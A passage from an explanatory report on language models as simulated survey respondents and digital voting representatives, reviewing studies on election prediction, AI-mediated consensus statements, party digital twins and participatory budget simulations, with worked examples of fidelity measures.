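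where F_P(k) is the share of people who gave answer k or a lower one, and F_Q(k) is the same share for the model. Suppose 30 per cent of residents oppose a plan, 20 per cent are neutral and 50 per cent support it. One model gives 10, 40 and 50 per cent. It has moved a fifth of the answers by one step, so the distance is |0.3 − 0.1| + |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.2. Another gives 10, 20 and 70 per cent, which moves the same number of answers by two steps, and the distance is 0.4. Counting misplaced answers would treat the two models as equally wrong, though one turned opponents into neutrals and the other turned them into supporters.

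When a question has only two answers, the distance is the difference between the real share of yes votes and the model's. In the street vote, it is 0.45 for Model A, 0.20 for Model B and 0 for Model C. Model B is closer than Model A to the real distribution but gets the decision wrong, because its smaller error moves the yes share across the 50 per cent line.

The distance between two separate groups of real respondents would rarely be zero, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calculates that distance as a human floor. For example, in a large town split 55 to 45, two random samples of 100 residents would differ by about 0.06 on average. A model whose distance from one sample is 0.06 matches it about as well as another sample of residents would.

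### How far people agree with themselves

Individual fidelity has a human benchmark too, because people don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues repeated their questions two weeks later, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Some studies divide a model's accuracy by this figure:

normalised accuracy = agreement between model and person / agreement between the person's two answers

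*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the often-cited 85 per cent for agents built from interviews is a ratio of this kind, not the share of answers that were right. On the figures from Park and colleagues, always giving the most common answer would have a normalised accuracy of 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent, so a score on this scale is informative only above about 75 per cent.

A model can exceed people's self-agreement, although researchers often call it a ceiling. Suppose a woman approves of a project 80 per cent of the times she is asked and rejects it the other 20 per cent, depending on her mood. Two of her answers match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. A model that always predicts approval is right 80 per cent of the time, so it predicts her next answer better than her last answer does, but it never predicts her rejections.

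Ahn and colleagues estimate a stricter limit from a survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 people twice, typically four weeks apart. They find that 61.2 per cent of the variation around the average answers is stable, meaning it appears both times, and treat the rest as noise. If the noise is unrelated to the model's predictions, no model can achieve an R² above 0.612. The model in that dataset scored 0.053, about 9 per cent of the maximum. People's inconsistency therefore explains only a small part of the model's failure to tell them apart.

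Apparent noise in people's answers may also include changes of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, answers to the same pair changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several advantages.

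Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer features, while others appeared to vary at random. If a voter gave a different answer because they were tired, a representative should probably follow their usual answer, but if they changed their mind after more thought, it should follow the new one. A retest score counts both cases as inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based only on people's choices are poor at showing how and why preferences change.

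Inconsistency in people's answers also limits how much outcome fidelity a model can achieve. Suppose each of the 100 people in the street vote had a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer on another day. If they voted again, the closure would fail to win a majority about one time in eight. A model that predicts the opposite result in such a close vote may have done no worse than a second vote by the same people.

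### Judging a representative by its effect on the outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, defines a good representative by what happens to the people represented, whereas all the measures above are based on what the model says or how it votes. The study describes a collective decision as a process in which participants act, a mechanism such as a voting rule or a mediator responds, and an outcome follows. Each participant receives a payoff, a number for how well the outcome suits them. A representative is good if replacing the person with it leaves the expected payoffs the same.

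Jarrett and colleagues argue that requiring the representative to copy everything the person would say is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because much of what people say has no effect on the decision. If a resident writes three angry paragraphs against a car park and the mechanism records only "opposed", a representative that writes one polite sentence has the same effect. It is too weak because a decision may take several rounds, and a small difference in the first can change what everyone responds to in the next. The second objection applies only to imperfect copies because, as they prove, a perfect copy always produces the same expected payoffs.

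Their measure, which they call representativity, is

R(π\*, π̃) = max L(E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ])

where π\* is how the people themselves behave, π̃ is how the group behaves with representatives in it, τ is the mechanism, ω is the outcome, Q gives each participant's payoff, and L measures the difference between the two sets of expected payoffs. Despite the name, a lower number is better. The maximum is over a chosen set of mechanisms and payoffs, so the measure records the worst case among them.

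The street vote shows why the set of mechanisms matters. Suppose each voter's payoff is 1 if they get the result they voted for and 0 if they don't. Under simple majority rule, Models A and C leave every payoff unchanged, while Model B reverses every payoff. If closing the street requires a two-thirds majority, the real vote of 55 to 45 leaves it open, as do Models B and C, but Model A's unanimous yes vote closes it. Only Model C gives the right result under both rules, and it could still fail if the council required a majority in every neighbourhood, because it assigns some votes to the wrong people.

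### The consensus-writing experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements instead of counting votes. In it, a language model mediates for a small group of people who never talk to one another directly. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should adopt a universal basic income. The model drafts a statement meant to express the group's common ground, everyone critiques the draft in writing, and the model revises it.

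*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that the mediator chooses its wording by a simulated election. One model writes candidate statements, for example 32 of them. Another uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The mediator therefore already uses AI representatives internally. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators in the experiments reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which had 5,734 participants. The preference was modest, at 56 per cent of comparisons according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

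Jarrett and colleagues used data from 1,662 of these discussions, held in groups of three to five with a total of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. The participants wrote 6,872 opinions and as many critiques. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, to write a participant's critique. One had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other had 30 billion.

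For each participant, the model received the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft statement, and the opinions and critiques the participant had written on other questions. When demographic details such as age, income and party replaced this other writing, the models predicted the real critiques much less accurately. Adding those details to the other writing made little difference. The researchers tested the models on 330 discussions with 462 participants, none of whom appeared in the training data. The models therefore learned how people write critiques from other participants, and had to predict what each test participant would say from the prompt.

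The researchers first compared the models' critiques with the participants' real ones. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. Without fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter model generated a critique doubting that there should be such a tax at all. With fine-tuning, it generated one that agreed with the draft and included the same worry about people leaving. The small fine-tuned model's critique contained only agreement and the comment that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". Across the test set, both fine-tuning and greater size brought the critiques closer to the real ones. The researchers measured closeness by the probability a model assigned to the real critique and by the judgment of PaLM 2, a larger Google model.

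The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's with critiques written by a model, had the mediator revise the statement again, and compared the result with the statement based on the real critiques. The estimated payoffs fell significantly when the critiques came from models that had not been fine-tuned. With the fine-tuned models they fell little or not at all, even when the whole group was replaced. PaLM 2 also judged each new statement against the original. When one critique was replaced, the weakest model scored 13 per cent below the ceiling, and the models were roughly equal. When the whole group's were replaced, the gap grew to 30 per cent, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

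Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator "disregards outlier critiques", and they suggest this is why replacing one critique had so little effect. This shows a weakness in judging representatives by outcomes. If the mediator ignores an unusual critique, anything written in its author's name leads to the same statement, so even a representative that writes nonsense meets the definition of a good one for that person. Taking the worst case over many mechanisms would guard against this, since some of them would respond to the critique, but the experiment used only one mediator.

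Other evidence suggests that this mediator doesn't neglect minorities in general. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views too much weight. Tessler and colleagues report that successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority. The mediator could both include minority views and ignore outliers if it responds to dissent that recurs in people's opinions and critiques but overlooks a single odd remark. Jarrett and colleagues give no figures for how often it ignores outliers, so it remains unclear how it treats a lone dissenter.

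Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. The payoffs came from a model that predicts how strongly each participant would agree with a statement, and no participant read the new statements. That model comes from the same line of research as the mediator, so its predictions are weaker evidence than participants' own judgments would be. If both are wrong about people who express themselves in an unusual way, the estimated payoffs will look fine even though those people are poorly represented. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the most solid basis for a representative's fidelity, and they call for tests in which people judge the results.

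The other limit is that the models replaced only the critique. Each model's prompt included the participant's own written opinion on the question. The model only had to predict how someone with a known view would react to a draft, which is much easier than predicting the view itself. The mediator also still had everyone's real opinions when it revised the statement, so those opinions could shape the result even if a critique was poor. A resident who doesn't vote provides no written opinion for a model to use. Jarrett and colleagues say they built their representatives for simulation and do not propose them as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

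## Predicting a person's vote from a profile or a record

When someone has given no opinion on a question, a model has to predict their vote from other information. This may be a few demographic traits, a record of past answers, a long interview, or training on choices that people have already made. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, set out the task in a way that covers all of these. They propose models that would vote for people who own shares through mutual funds, few of whom have any say in how the fund votes. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. For each investor i and proposal pₖ, the model would estimate

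P(yᵢₖ = 1 | xᵢ, pₖ)

which is the probability that the investor supports the proposal, given xᵢ, the information about that investor.

If the model works from a prompt alone, only the description xᵢ differs between investors, so two people with the same description get the same prediction. Fine-tuning on past choices can improve accuracy, but Fulay and colleagues warn that a model trained on one kind of decision may do badly on others. The fund could count each predicted probability of a yes vote as a fraction of a vote, or round it to a yes or a no. If 100 investors with equal holdings each have a 60 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, counting fractions gives 60 votes in favour and rounding gives 100.

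Ordinary statistics can estimate the same probability. A regression uses survey data to estimate how much each trait raises or lowers the odds of each answer, then uses those estimates to predict other people's answers. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can inspect it. A language model is therefore worth using only if it predicts better than the regression or if no suitable survey exists.

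### Profiles of German voters

Much of the early work on simulated voters came from the United States, where a voter usually chooses between two parties. *Vox Populi, Vox AI* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a harder case, Germany's 2017 election, in which six main parties competed. It used profiles, written in German, of 1,905 people who had told a survey how they voted. Each profile gave the person's age, gender, education, income, employment, religiosity and region (east or west), along with their left-right position, the party they identified with (if any), and their views on immigration and income inequality. GPT-3.5 then completed a sentence about how the person had voted, five times for each profile.

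On average, 46 per cent of the predictions matched the person's reported vote. To see which voters the model got wrong, the researchers calculated an F1 score for each party, which combines two rates. For the AfD, a far-right party, precision is the share of predicted AfD voters who really voted AfD, and recall is the share of real AfD voters whom the model found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

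Suppose a survey contains 100 AfD voters, and a model labels 50 people as AfD voters, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.6 (30 of 50), its recall is 0.3 (30 of 100), and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4. GPT-3.5's F1 score was 0.6 for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) but only about 0.3 for the AfD and for the FDP, a pro-business liberal party.

GPT-3.5's totals were also skewed, with too many abstentions, too many votes for the Greens and the Left, and too few for the FDP, the AfD and the small parties. Its totals for the two largest parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, did not differ significantly from the survey's. Many of the individual predictions behind those two totals were wrong, but the errors roughly cancelled out.

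The skew arose mainly because GPT-3.5 relied heavily on the party a person identified with. This works for loyal supporters, but only half of the people who voted for the FDP, the AfD or a small party identified with the party they voted for. The model also largely missed what makes voters rule a party out. In the survey, people who identified with the Greens were especially unlikely to vote AfD, and vice versa. People who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote AfD, but GPT-3.5 picked up only the link to the Green vote.

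Some other patterns in its predictions resembled stereotypes. It was more likely to predict a vote for the Left or the AfD if a person lived in the east, and for the Greens or the Left if the person was a woman. The survey showed neither effect once the regression accounted for the other traits.

That regression used the same traits and predicted votes better than GPT-3.5 for every party. Its F1 score was 0.62 overall and above 0.5 for both the AfD and the FDP. The comparison slightly favors the regression, which was fitted to the respondents' actual votes and seems to have been scored on the same people, so its lead might shrink with new voters. Still, a researcher who already has such a survey would have no reason to use GPT-3.5, which would be most useful for an election where nobody has collected data on how people voted.

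Even in the United States, researchers have reached different conclusions about how well simulated respondents work. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 closely matched real respondents. Von der Heyde and colleagues contrast this with work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-3.5 answer as participants in the American National Election Study. The average answers were close to the real ones, but they varied less, and the links between people's traits and their answers differed from those in the real data. The answers also changed with the wording of the prompt and the date on which the researchers ran the model. A survey researcher can average over such changes, but a voter would have good reason to object if their ballot depended on the month in which someone ran the model.

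### A forecast for 27 countries

GPT-3.5's training data ran to June 2021, so it probably included news about the 2017 German result. A model used to fill in missing votes would not have such news. In *United in Diversity*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 Turbo predict the European Parliament election of June 2024 before it took place, and also tested two other models. They used profiles of about 26,000 eligible voters in all 27 member states, drawn from a survey of May and June 2023. One profile describes a 28-year-old German woman with a university education who lives in a big city, is very interested in politics, leans to the centre-left and tends to trust the European Union. The researchers listed the competing parties in the prompt and asked whether she would vote, and for which party.

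The researchers compared the predicted totals with the official results, so the study measures errors by country and party but can't show how often the models predicted a particular person's vote correctly. In a talk on the findings, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83 per cent, when the actual figure was 49. It correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. Its average error on a party's share of the vote was between 7 and 15 percentage points, more than many European parties receive.

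Some of the excess turnout may come from the profiles, since people who answer surveys tend to vote more than people who don't. But turnout across the EU was about 51 per cent at the previous election, in 2019, so predicting no change would have been far more accurate than the model and within a few points of the actual figure. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), a notice published just after the vote, describes a large gap between the model's predictions and both the polls and the results.

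Turnout predictions were most accurate in countries where turnout was high, as one would expect from a model that predicts high turnout nearly everywhere. Predictions of both turnout and party shares were less accurate in eastern Europe, particularly in countries with Slavic languages. Party share predictions were also less accurate for parties that were neither green nor left-wing, which fits the German result.

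Writing the prompts in the voters' own language generally made the turnout predictions worse, although the Polish ones were already so poor that they hardly changed. Predictions of party shares were more accurate with English prompts for Germany and Sweden, but slightly more accurate with French and Polish prompts for France and Poland. Removing the political attitudes and keeping only demographic traits made the predictions worse in every language.

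Llama 3.1, an open model Meta released after the election, showed a similar pattern. It overestimated turnout even more, but its errors on party shares were smaller. Mistral 7B, a small French model, couldn't do the task and gave replies such as "Difficult to say with certainty".

A newer model may know more about Slovak parties, but a profile also sets a limit that no model can pass. People with the same profile vote differently, and a model that sees only the profile has to treat them alike. The highest accuracy it can expect is

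Σₓ P(x) · maxᵧ P(y | x)

where P(x) is the share of voters with profile x and the second term is the share of them who chose that profile's most popular option. If 60 per cent of the people who match the 28-year-old German's description vote Green, the best possible guess for each of them is Green, and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Only more information about each person can raise the limit.

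### Past answers and long interviews

Small and colleagues (2023), cited by Fulay and colleagues, gave language models a person's votes on some policy statements and had them predict the person's votes on others. The predictions were accurate and well calibrated, so when a model put the chance of agreement at 70 per cent, people agreed about 70 per cent of the time.

The natural baseline for such records is matrix completion, the method behind many film recommendations. It puts voters in the rows of a table and questions in the columns, and fills each gap using the answers of people with similar records. If most residents who opposed the car park and supported the cycle lane also want the herb garden, it predicts that another resident with the same record will want it too. The method works without the text of the questions, but it can't predict votes on a proposal that nobody has voted on.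 A language model is most likely to be useful for these new proposals, because it can read them and relate them to the old ones.

Researchers call a model a digital twin when it has a detailed record of one person and answers as that person. The tests by Ahn and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that a long record isn't enough. Even when given each participant's past survey answers, GPT-4.1 could barely tell participants apart.

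These results don't necessarily contradict those of Small and colleagues, who predicted missing votes from known votes on statements of the same kind. Ahn and colleagues instead tested whether a general record could predict reactions in a variety of survey experiments. How close the old questions are to the new one may matter more than how many there are.

Park and colleagues interviewed their 1,052 participants at length, letting them explain themselves in their own words, and put the transcripts into the agents' prompts. The agents gave the participant's actual answer about 68 per cent of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent. Always choosing the most common answer would have given about eight or nine fewer correct answers in every hundred.

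That is a real gain, and it comes from information about individuals, which predicting the most common answer for everyone does not use. Fulay and colleagues also report that predictions based on richer personal information showed less bias between groups than those based on group labels. A regression that used a few dozen earlier answers from the same people would be a harder comparison, and it matters because a short questionnaire is much cheaper than a long interview.

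Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time investors spend teaching an AI representative and how well it represents them. This matters for systems meant to help residents who don't vote, because someone who won't spend ten minutes on a ballot is unlikely to give a long interview first. The residents who give the interview may be those who would have voted anyway.

### Training on the choices of Brazilian volunteers

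Fine-tuning uses people's choices to change the model itself. The Brazilian experiment in Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation first appeared in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024). The experiment's 67 policies ranged from a higher minimum wage to more privatisation. Seven came only from the programme of a third candidate, Ciro Gomes, and the rest came from the programmes of Lula, Bolsonaro or both.

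The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, or about 33 each. The 67 policies form 2,211 possible pairs, so each person judged less than 2 per cent of them. A personal voting agent would have to predict a person's choices on the pairs that person had not judged.

Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Each training example described a participant, such as a young, left-wing man with a degree who lived in Rio de Janeiro, then gave two policies and the participant's choice. A second version of each example listed the policies in the opposite order, because models often pick whichever option comes first. Without fine-tuning, these models always did.

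In the test, a model fine-tuned on other people's choices received only a description of a new participant and two policies. It would therefore make identical predictions for two left-wing graduates of the same age group, sex and city. At this stage the model was still working from a demographic profile, although it was better trained.

Llama 2 predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 per cent, Mistral 69.4 per cent and Falcon 69.3 per cent. The other two models were Llama 3 and Gemma. Random guessing would be right half the time, and BERT, a much smaller and older language model, did no better after its own training on the data.

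The researchers compared the six models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose policies from Lula's programme and conservatives from Bolsonaro's. The rule represents an ordinary election, in which a voter must accept a candidate's whole programme. The researchers grouped the choices by the participant's politics and the programme concerned, which gave four comparisons for each model. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved left-wing participants and Bolsonaro's policies. For left-wing participants and Lula's policies, every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the rule.

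When both policies came from the same programme, the bundle rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time.

This shows that the models had learned more than party loyalty, but not that they had learned much about individuals. The models could learn from the training data which policies were generally popular, while the bundle rule had no access to that information. Suppose 75 people out of 100 prefer better careers for teachers to easier access to firearms. Predicting the teachers' policy for everyone would be right 75 per cent of the time. Popularity could also explain the models' success within a single programme, because some of Lula's policies are more popular than others with nearly everybody. Gudiño and colleagues tested neither a popularity rule nor a regression, so nobody can tell how much of the 76.7 per cent depended on the person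 described.

All six models predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree. Left-wing people were overrepresented among the volunteers, but the gap remained after the researchers trained new models on equal numbers from each group. Differences by age were smaller and appeared in only three models. Some models predicted women's choices better, and others men's.

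The order of the options still affected the models' answers after training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon generally gave the same answer in both orders more than 70 per cent of the time, but the other models, including Llama 2, which had the highest accuracy, did not reach that level. In a real vote, many of Llama 2's ballots would depend on which policy was listed first.

### Estimating the whole group from a few members

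Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether predicted choices could improve an estimate of what the whole group wanted. They measured a policy's popularity by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose policy i over policy j. A policy that won 60 of its 80 comparisons has a win rate of 0.75.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on the choices of a random sample of participants and had it predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants from their profiles. They then calculated win rates from the real and predicted choices combined, and used R², the squared correlation, to compare them with the win rates for all 267 people.

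With a sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, the real choices alone gave an R² of about 0.30. Adding the predicted choices of roughly 50 more people raised the R² to about 0.75. With a 25 per cent sample, the gain was still 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers consider the method effective for samples below about 30 per cent.

The gain at 5 per cent was large partly because the sample contained so little information. Thirteen people made only about 430 choices in total, so each policy appeared in about 13 comparisons, and a few unusual answers could change its win rate a lot. Any method that shared information between similar policies would have made the estimates steadier. A language model can do this because it can recognise similarities, such as those between two health policies. The study didn't include a standard statistical model of paired comparisons with a correction for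 small samples, which could have shown how much of the gain required a language model.

Changing which traits appeared in the profiles made little difference to the estimates, which suggests that the models mainly added information about which policies were popular in general. That may be enough to estimate the group's overall preferences, since individual differences partly cancel out, but it doesn't make the model a good representative of any of the people whose choices it filled in.

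Two further tests suggest that data on people's real choices improves the estimates. The estimates were worse, especially with larger samples, when the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a summary of the participant's favoured programme instead of fine-tuning it. The gain was larger when the model predicted further choices by people already in the sample than when it predicted choices by new people. Gudiño and colleagues suspect that this is because the model could draw on some of each person's own choices. Such a model is closer to the personal agent Hidalgo described in 2018.

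The participants were volunteers, and the researchers treated them as the whole population to be estimated, so the results can't be generalized to Brazilians as a whole. They conclude that the models they tested are not ready for use in a full system of this kind.

### From lawmakers to parties

Members of parliament, unlike most citizens, leave a long public record of their political choices. In a later part of the dissertation, Gudiño-Rosero uses such records to build digital twins of whole parties. Because a party's members disagree with one another, Gudiño-Rosero examines whether a statement written in the party's name reflects their different views. The twin can't be judged right or wrong in the way that a prediction of one person's vote can.

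The data cover 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. For each policy area, GPT-4o mini turned each lawmaker's votes, speeches and related documents from 2003 to 2023 into a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts. The graph connects documents to the policies in them, the lawmaker's votes, and the people each policy affects. An AI representative of the lawmaker could search the graph and trace a claim back to a speech or a vote.

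The test used 12 legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. For each project, every AI representative received its lawmaker's recorded vote and wrote a statement of the lawmaker's position and reasons, which had to be consistent with that vote. The study therefore tests whether a model can reconstruct a lawmaker's reasons, not whether it can predict the vote.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, acted as mediator and wrote four short versions of a party statement. The AI representatives commented on what each version left out or distorted and gave a one-sentence verdict on it. A program compared the meaning of each verdict with five reference sentences, numbered from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and converted the similarities into probabilities. The rating was the average of the five numbers, weighted by these probabilities. For example, a verdict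 with a probability of 0.1 for 3, 0.2 for 4 and 0.7 for 5 gets a rating of 4.6. The version with the highest average rating went into the next round together with the comments. There were five rounds.

To measure how much of the party a statement reflected, Gudiño-Rosero grouped its lawmakers into factions according to how they had voted in parliament. A statement covers a faction if the average rating from that faction's AI representatives is at least 3.75 out of 5. Its coverage is the share of factions it covers:

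C(S) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[r̄ₖ ≥ 3.75]

where K is the number of factions and r̄ₖ is the average rating in faction k. If three factions give average ratings of 4.4, 3.9 and 3.2, the coverage is two thirds. A faction of two lawmakers counts as much as a faction of twenty.

The same AI representatives also rated the party's official press release on the project. The coverage gap is

Δ = C̄ − h

where C̄ is the average coverage of the mediator's four versions and h is the coverage of the press release. A positive gap means that the generated statements reached more factions. Gudiño-Rosero counted a project as an improvement only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval was above zero after five rounds. As a check, he repeated the comparison with ratings based on what the lawmakers had said in speeches about the same projects.

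| Party | Improvements, ratings from past records | Improvements, ratings from speeches on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

Across all parties, the generated statements did better in 47 of 62 cases. One of the projects was a proposal to put 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income into a climate fund each year. The Centre opposed it in a press release because of the cost, the possible need for new taxes, and the money the government already spends on climate protection and biodiversity. The generated statement also opposed it and gave most of the same reasons, but it left out biodiversity and added that the fund could burden the cantons (Switzerland's regional governments)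 and give the federal government too much power.

Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the advantage is concentrated among left and centre parties, and that the overall pattern holds with the ratings based on speeches. It doesn't hold well for the Liberals, who fall from nine improvements in ten to three in seven. The two sets of ratings also often disagreed about the press releases. Their correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but 0.43 for the Liberals, 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The Centre has one of the best results in the table, even though its AI representatives' ratings were only weakly related to what its lawmakers said about the projects.

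The comparison also favors the mediator, which revised its statements over several rounds to satisfy the same AI representatives that later scored them. The party wrote its press release for voters, often to show unity. A simpler baseline would be a statement that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one attempt from the party's name and a summary of the project. If that also beat the press releases, the twenty years of records would have added little.

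A statement with full coverage may still hide disagreements between factions that voters want to know about. Gudiño-Rosero points out that the measure records only whether each faction can recognise its view in the text. The measure also depends entirely on models' judgments of what lawmakers would accept. The lawmakers could test those judgments by reading both texts and choosing the one that represents them better.

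## Simulated voters in a participatory budget

A budget vote is a harder test for a model than a yes-or-no question, because each ballot picks several projects from a long list. Yang and colleagues ran one of the first such tests, comparing the ballots of 180 students in Zurich with those of 180 simulated voters. They used two models that are now several generations old, GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI (late 2023) and LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

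The students' ballots came from an earlier online experiment. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), the participants were students at Zurich's two major universities. They had 60,000 francs to spend, a third of the total cost of the 24 projects on the list. Each project belonged to one of four districts (north, south, east or west) and one of three categories (nature, culture or transport), and cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs. The list had one project for each combination, such as bird houses in the west for 5,000 francs and more night buses in the north for 10,000.

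Yang and colleagues gave the simulated voters the same list, told them that they were university students in Zurich, and asked them to choose what they would personally like the city to fund. The researchers then varied the persona, the ballot format, the order and numbering of the list, the temperature, and whether to tell the voters to reason first.

### What the personas added

The survey asked students to divide 100 points among the three categories. A score above 50 became "a strong preference" in the persona, a score from 33 to 50 became a plain preference, and the persona left out anything lower. A student who gave transport 60 points, nature 30 and culture 10 therefore got the same description as one who gave 60, 10 and 30, if their other answers matched.

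The prompts with and without personas are otherwise identical, so comparing the resulting ballots shows how much the personas help. For ballots of exactly five projects, the table gives the average overlap between each simulated ballot and the student's own (Jaccard similarity) and the agreement between the simulated and actual collective rankings (Kendall's tau).

| Simulated voters | Overlap with the student's ballot | Match with the students' ranking |
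|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no persona | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, persona | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no persona | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, persona | 0.30 | 0.54 |

An overlap of 0.30 means that GPT-4 picked a little over two of a student's five projects, compared with about one and a half without a persona and one by random choice. GPT-4 reproduced the students' collective ranking better than their individual ballots. A tau of 0.54 means that its voters put about 77 per cent of all pairs of projects in the same order as the students did, up from about 70 per cent without personas. LLaMA-2's ranking without personas was no better than a random one.

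Part of the gain from personas may come from correcting GPT-4's overall bias rather than from telling students apart. Without personas, GPT-4 gave free bicycle repair workshops more than five times the students' share of votes, and gave five of the projects, including a children's festival, virtually none. Yang and colleagues suspect that this reflects a stereotype of what university students want. LLaMA-2 instead gave the children's festival almost eleven times the students' share. Personas that mention nature and culture would correct GPT-4's excess of votes for cycling projects, and so raise the average overlap, even if each persona were assigned to the wrong student. The study doesn't report a test with randomly swapped personas, which would show how much of the gain depends on matching them to the right students. It also doesn't report the overlap from assigning every student the five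 most popular projects.

The personas also caused a new error by making GPT-4's voters favour their own interests more than the students did. Students typically gave nearly half of their votes to projects that matched their stated district and category. Random ballots would give a quarter to any one district and a third to any one category, so the students favoured their own interests only moderately. One simulated student from the west, with a strong preference for culture, chose five projects in the west. Only two of them were cultural, although the ballot's explanation described "a strong emphasis on cultural enrichment".

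Yang and colleagues take the students' broader choices as a sign that people also consider the interests of others. That may be right, but a student who lives in the north may also cycle through the east every day, and the persona cannot show this. The design of the project list probably made the problem worse. Its columns, unlike those of most real ballots, match the personas' descriptions of students by district, category and concern about cost, so a model can fill in a ballot by matching words.

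LLaMA-2 leaned towards cheaper projects, while the students gave their highest votes to more expensive ones. Yang and colleagues count the models' attention to cost as a possible advantage. However, the experiment paid students more if their chosen projects won more of the budget, which gave them a reason to pick expensive ones. The models' prompt didn't mention payment. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* found no systematic rise in votes for costlier projects, so the payment may explain only part of the difference.

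The closest later test with newer models is the Aarau study by Majumdar and colleagues, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. It used a real city vote and residents of all kinds, which removes two of the Zurich study's main weaknesses. The models still matched individual voters poorly. On a measure that compares projects two at a time, the match averaged 5.7 per cent for the real ballots and 28 per cent for a hypothetical vote in the survey beforehand. In American presidential elections, where voters chose between two options, it was 84.5 per cent. These percentages are not on the same scale as the Zurich overlaps, but both studies found the collective result easier to reproduce than the individual ballots.

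In the Aarau study, removing people's stated project preferences from the personas lowered the match by 18.1 per cent, more than removing anything else. Removing their political interests lowered it by only 3.5 per cent. A small neural network trained on the same information matched individual ballots slightly better than the language models, by 1.7 per cent.

Exaggerated personas persist in newer models, at least in surveys. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to the frontier of the time, on American and international survey data. All four treated people's demographic identity as far more predictive of their attitudes than it is, on nearly every combination of question and group. Those personas described demographic groups, while Zurich's described stated interests, so the two errors may have different causes,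 although in both cases the models relied too heavily on the few facts they had.

### The ballot format

If voters' preferences are stable, changing only the ballot format should have little effect on how the 24 projects rank. The average rank correlation (tau) between the four formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. The format that agreed best with the others was ranking for the students and distributing ten points for GPT-4. For LLaMA-2, ranking agreed least with the others.

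When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved between two and all 24, with a median of ten. GPT-4's ballots had a median of five and a much narrower range, while LLaMA-2's clustered around seven. The number of approvals therefore reflects how easily satisfied each student is, and the models reproduced little of this variation. LLaMA-2 also often assigned more than its ten points, so the researchers had to rescale its ballots before counting them.

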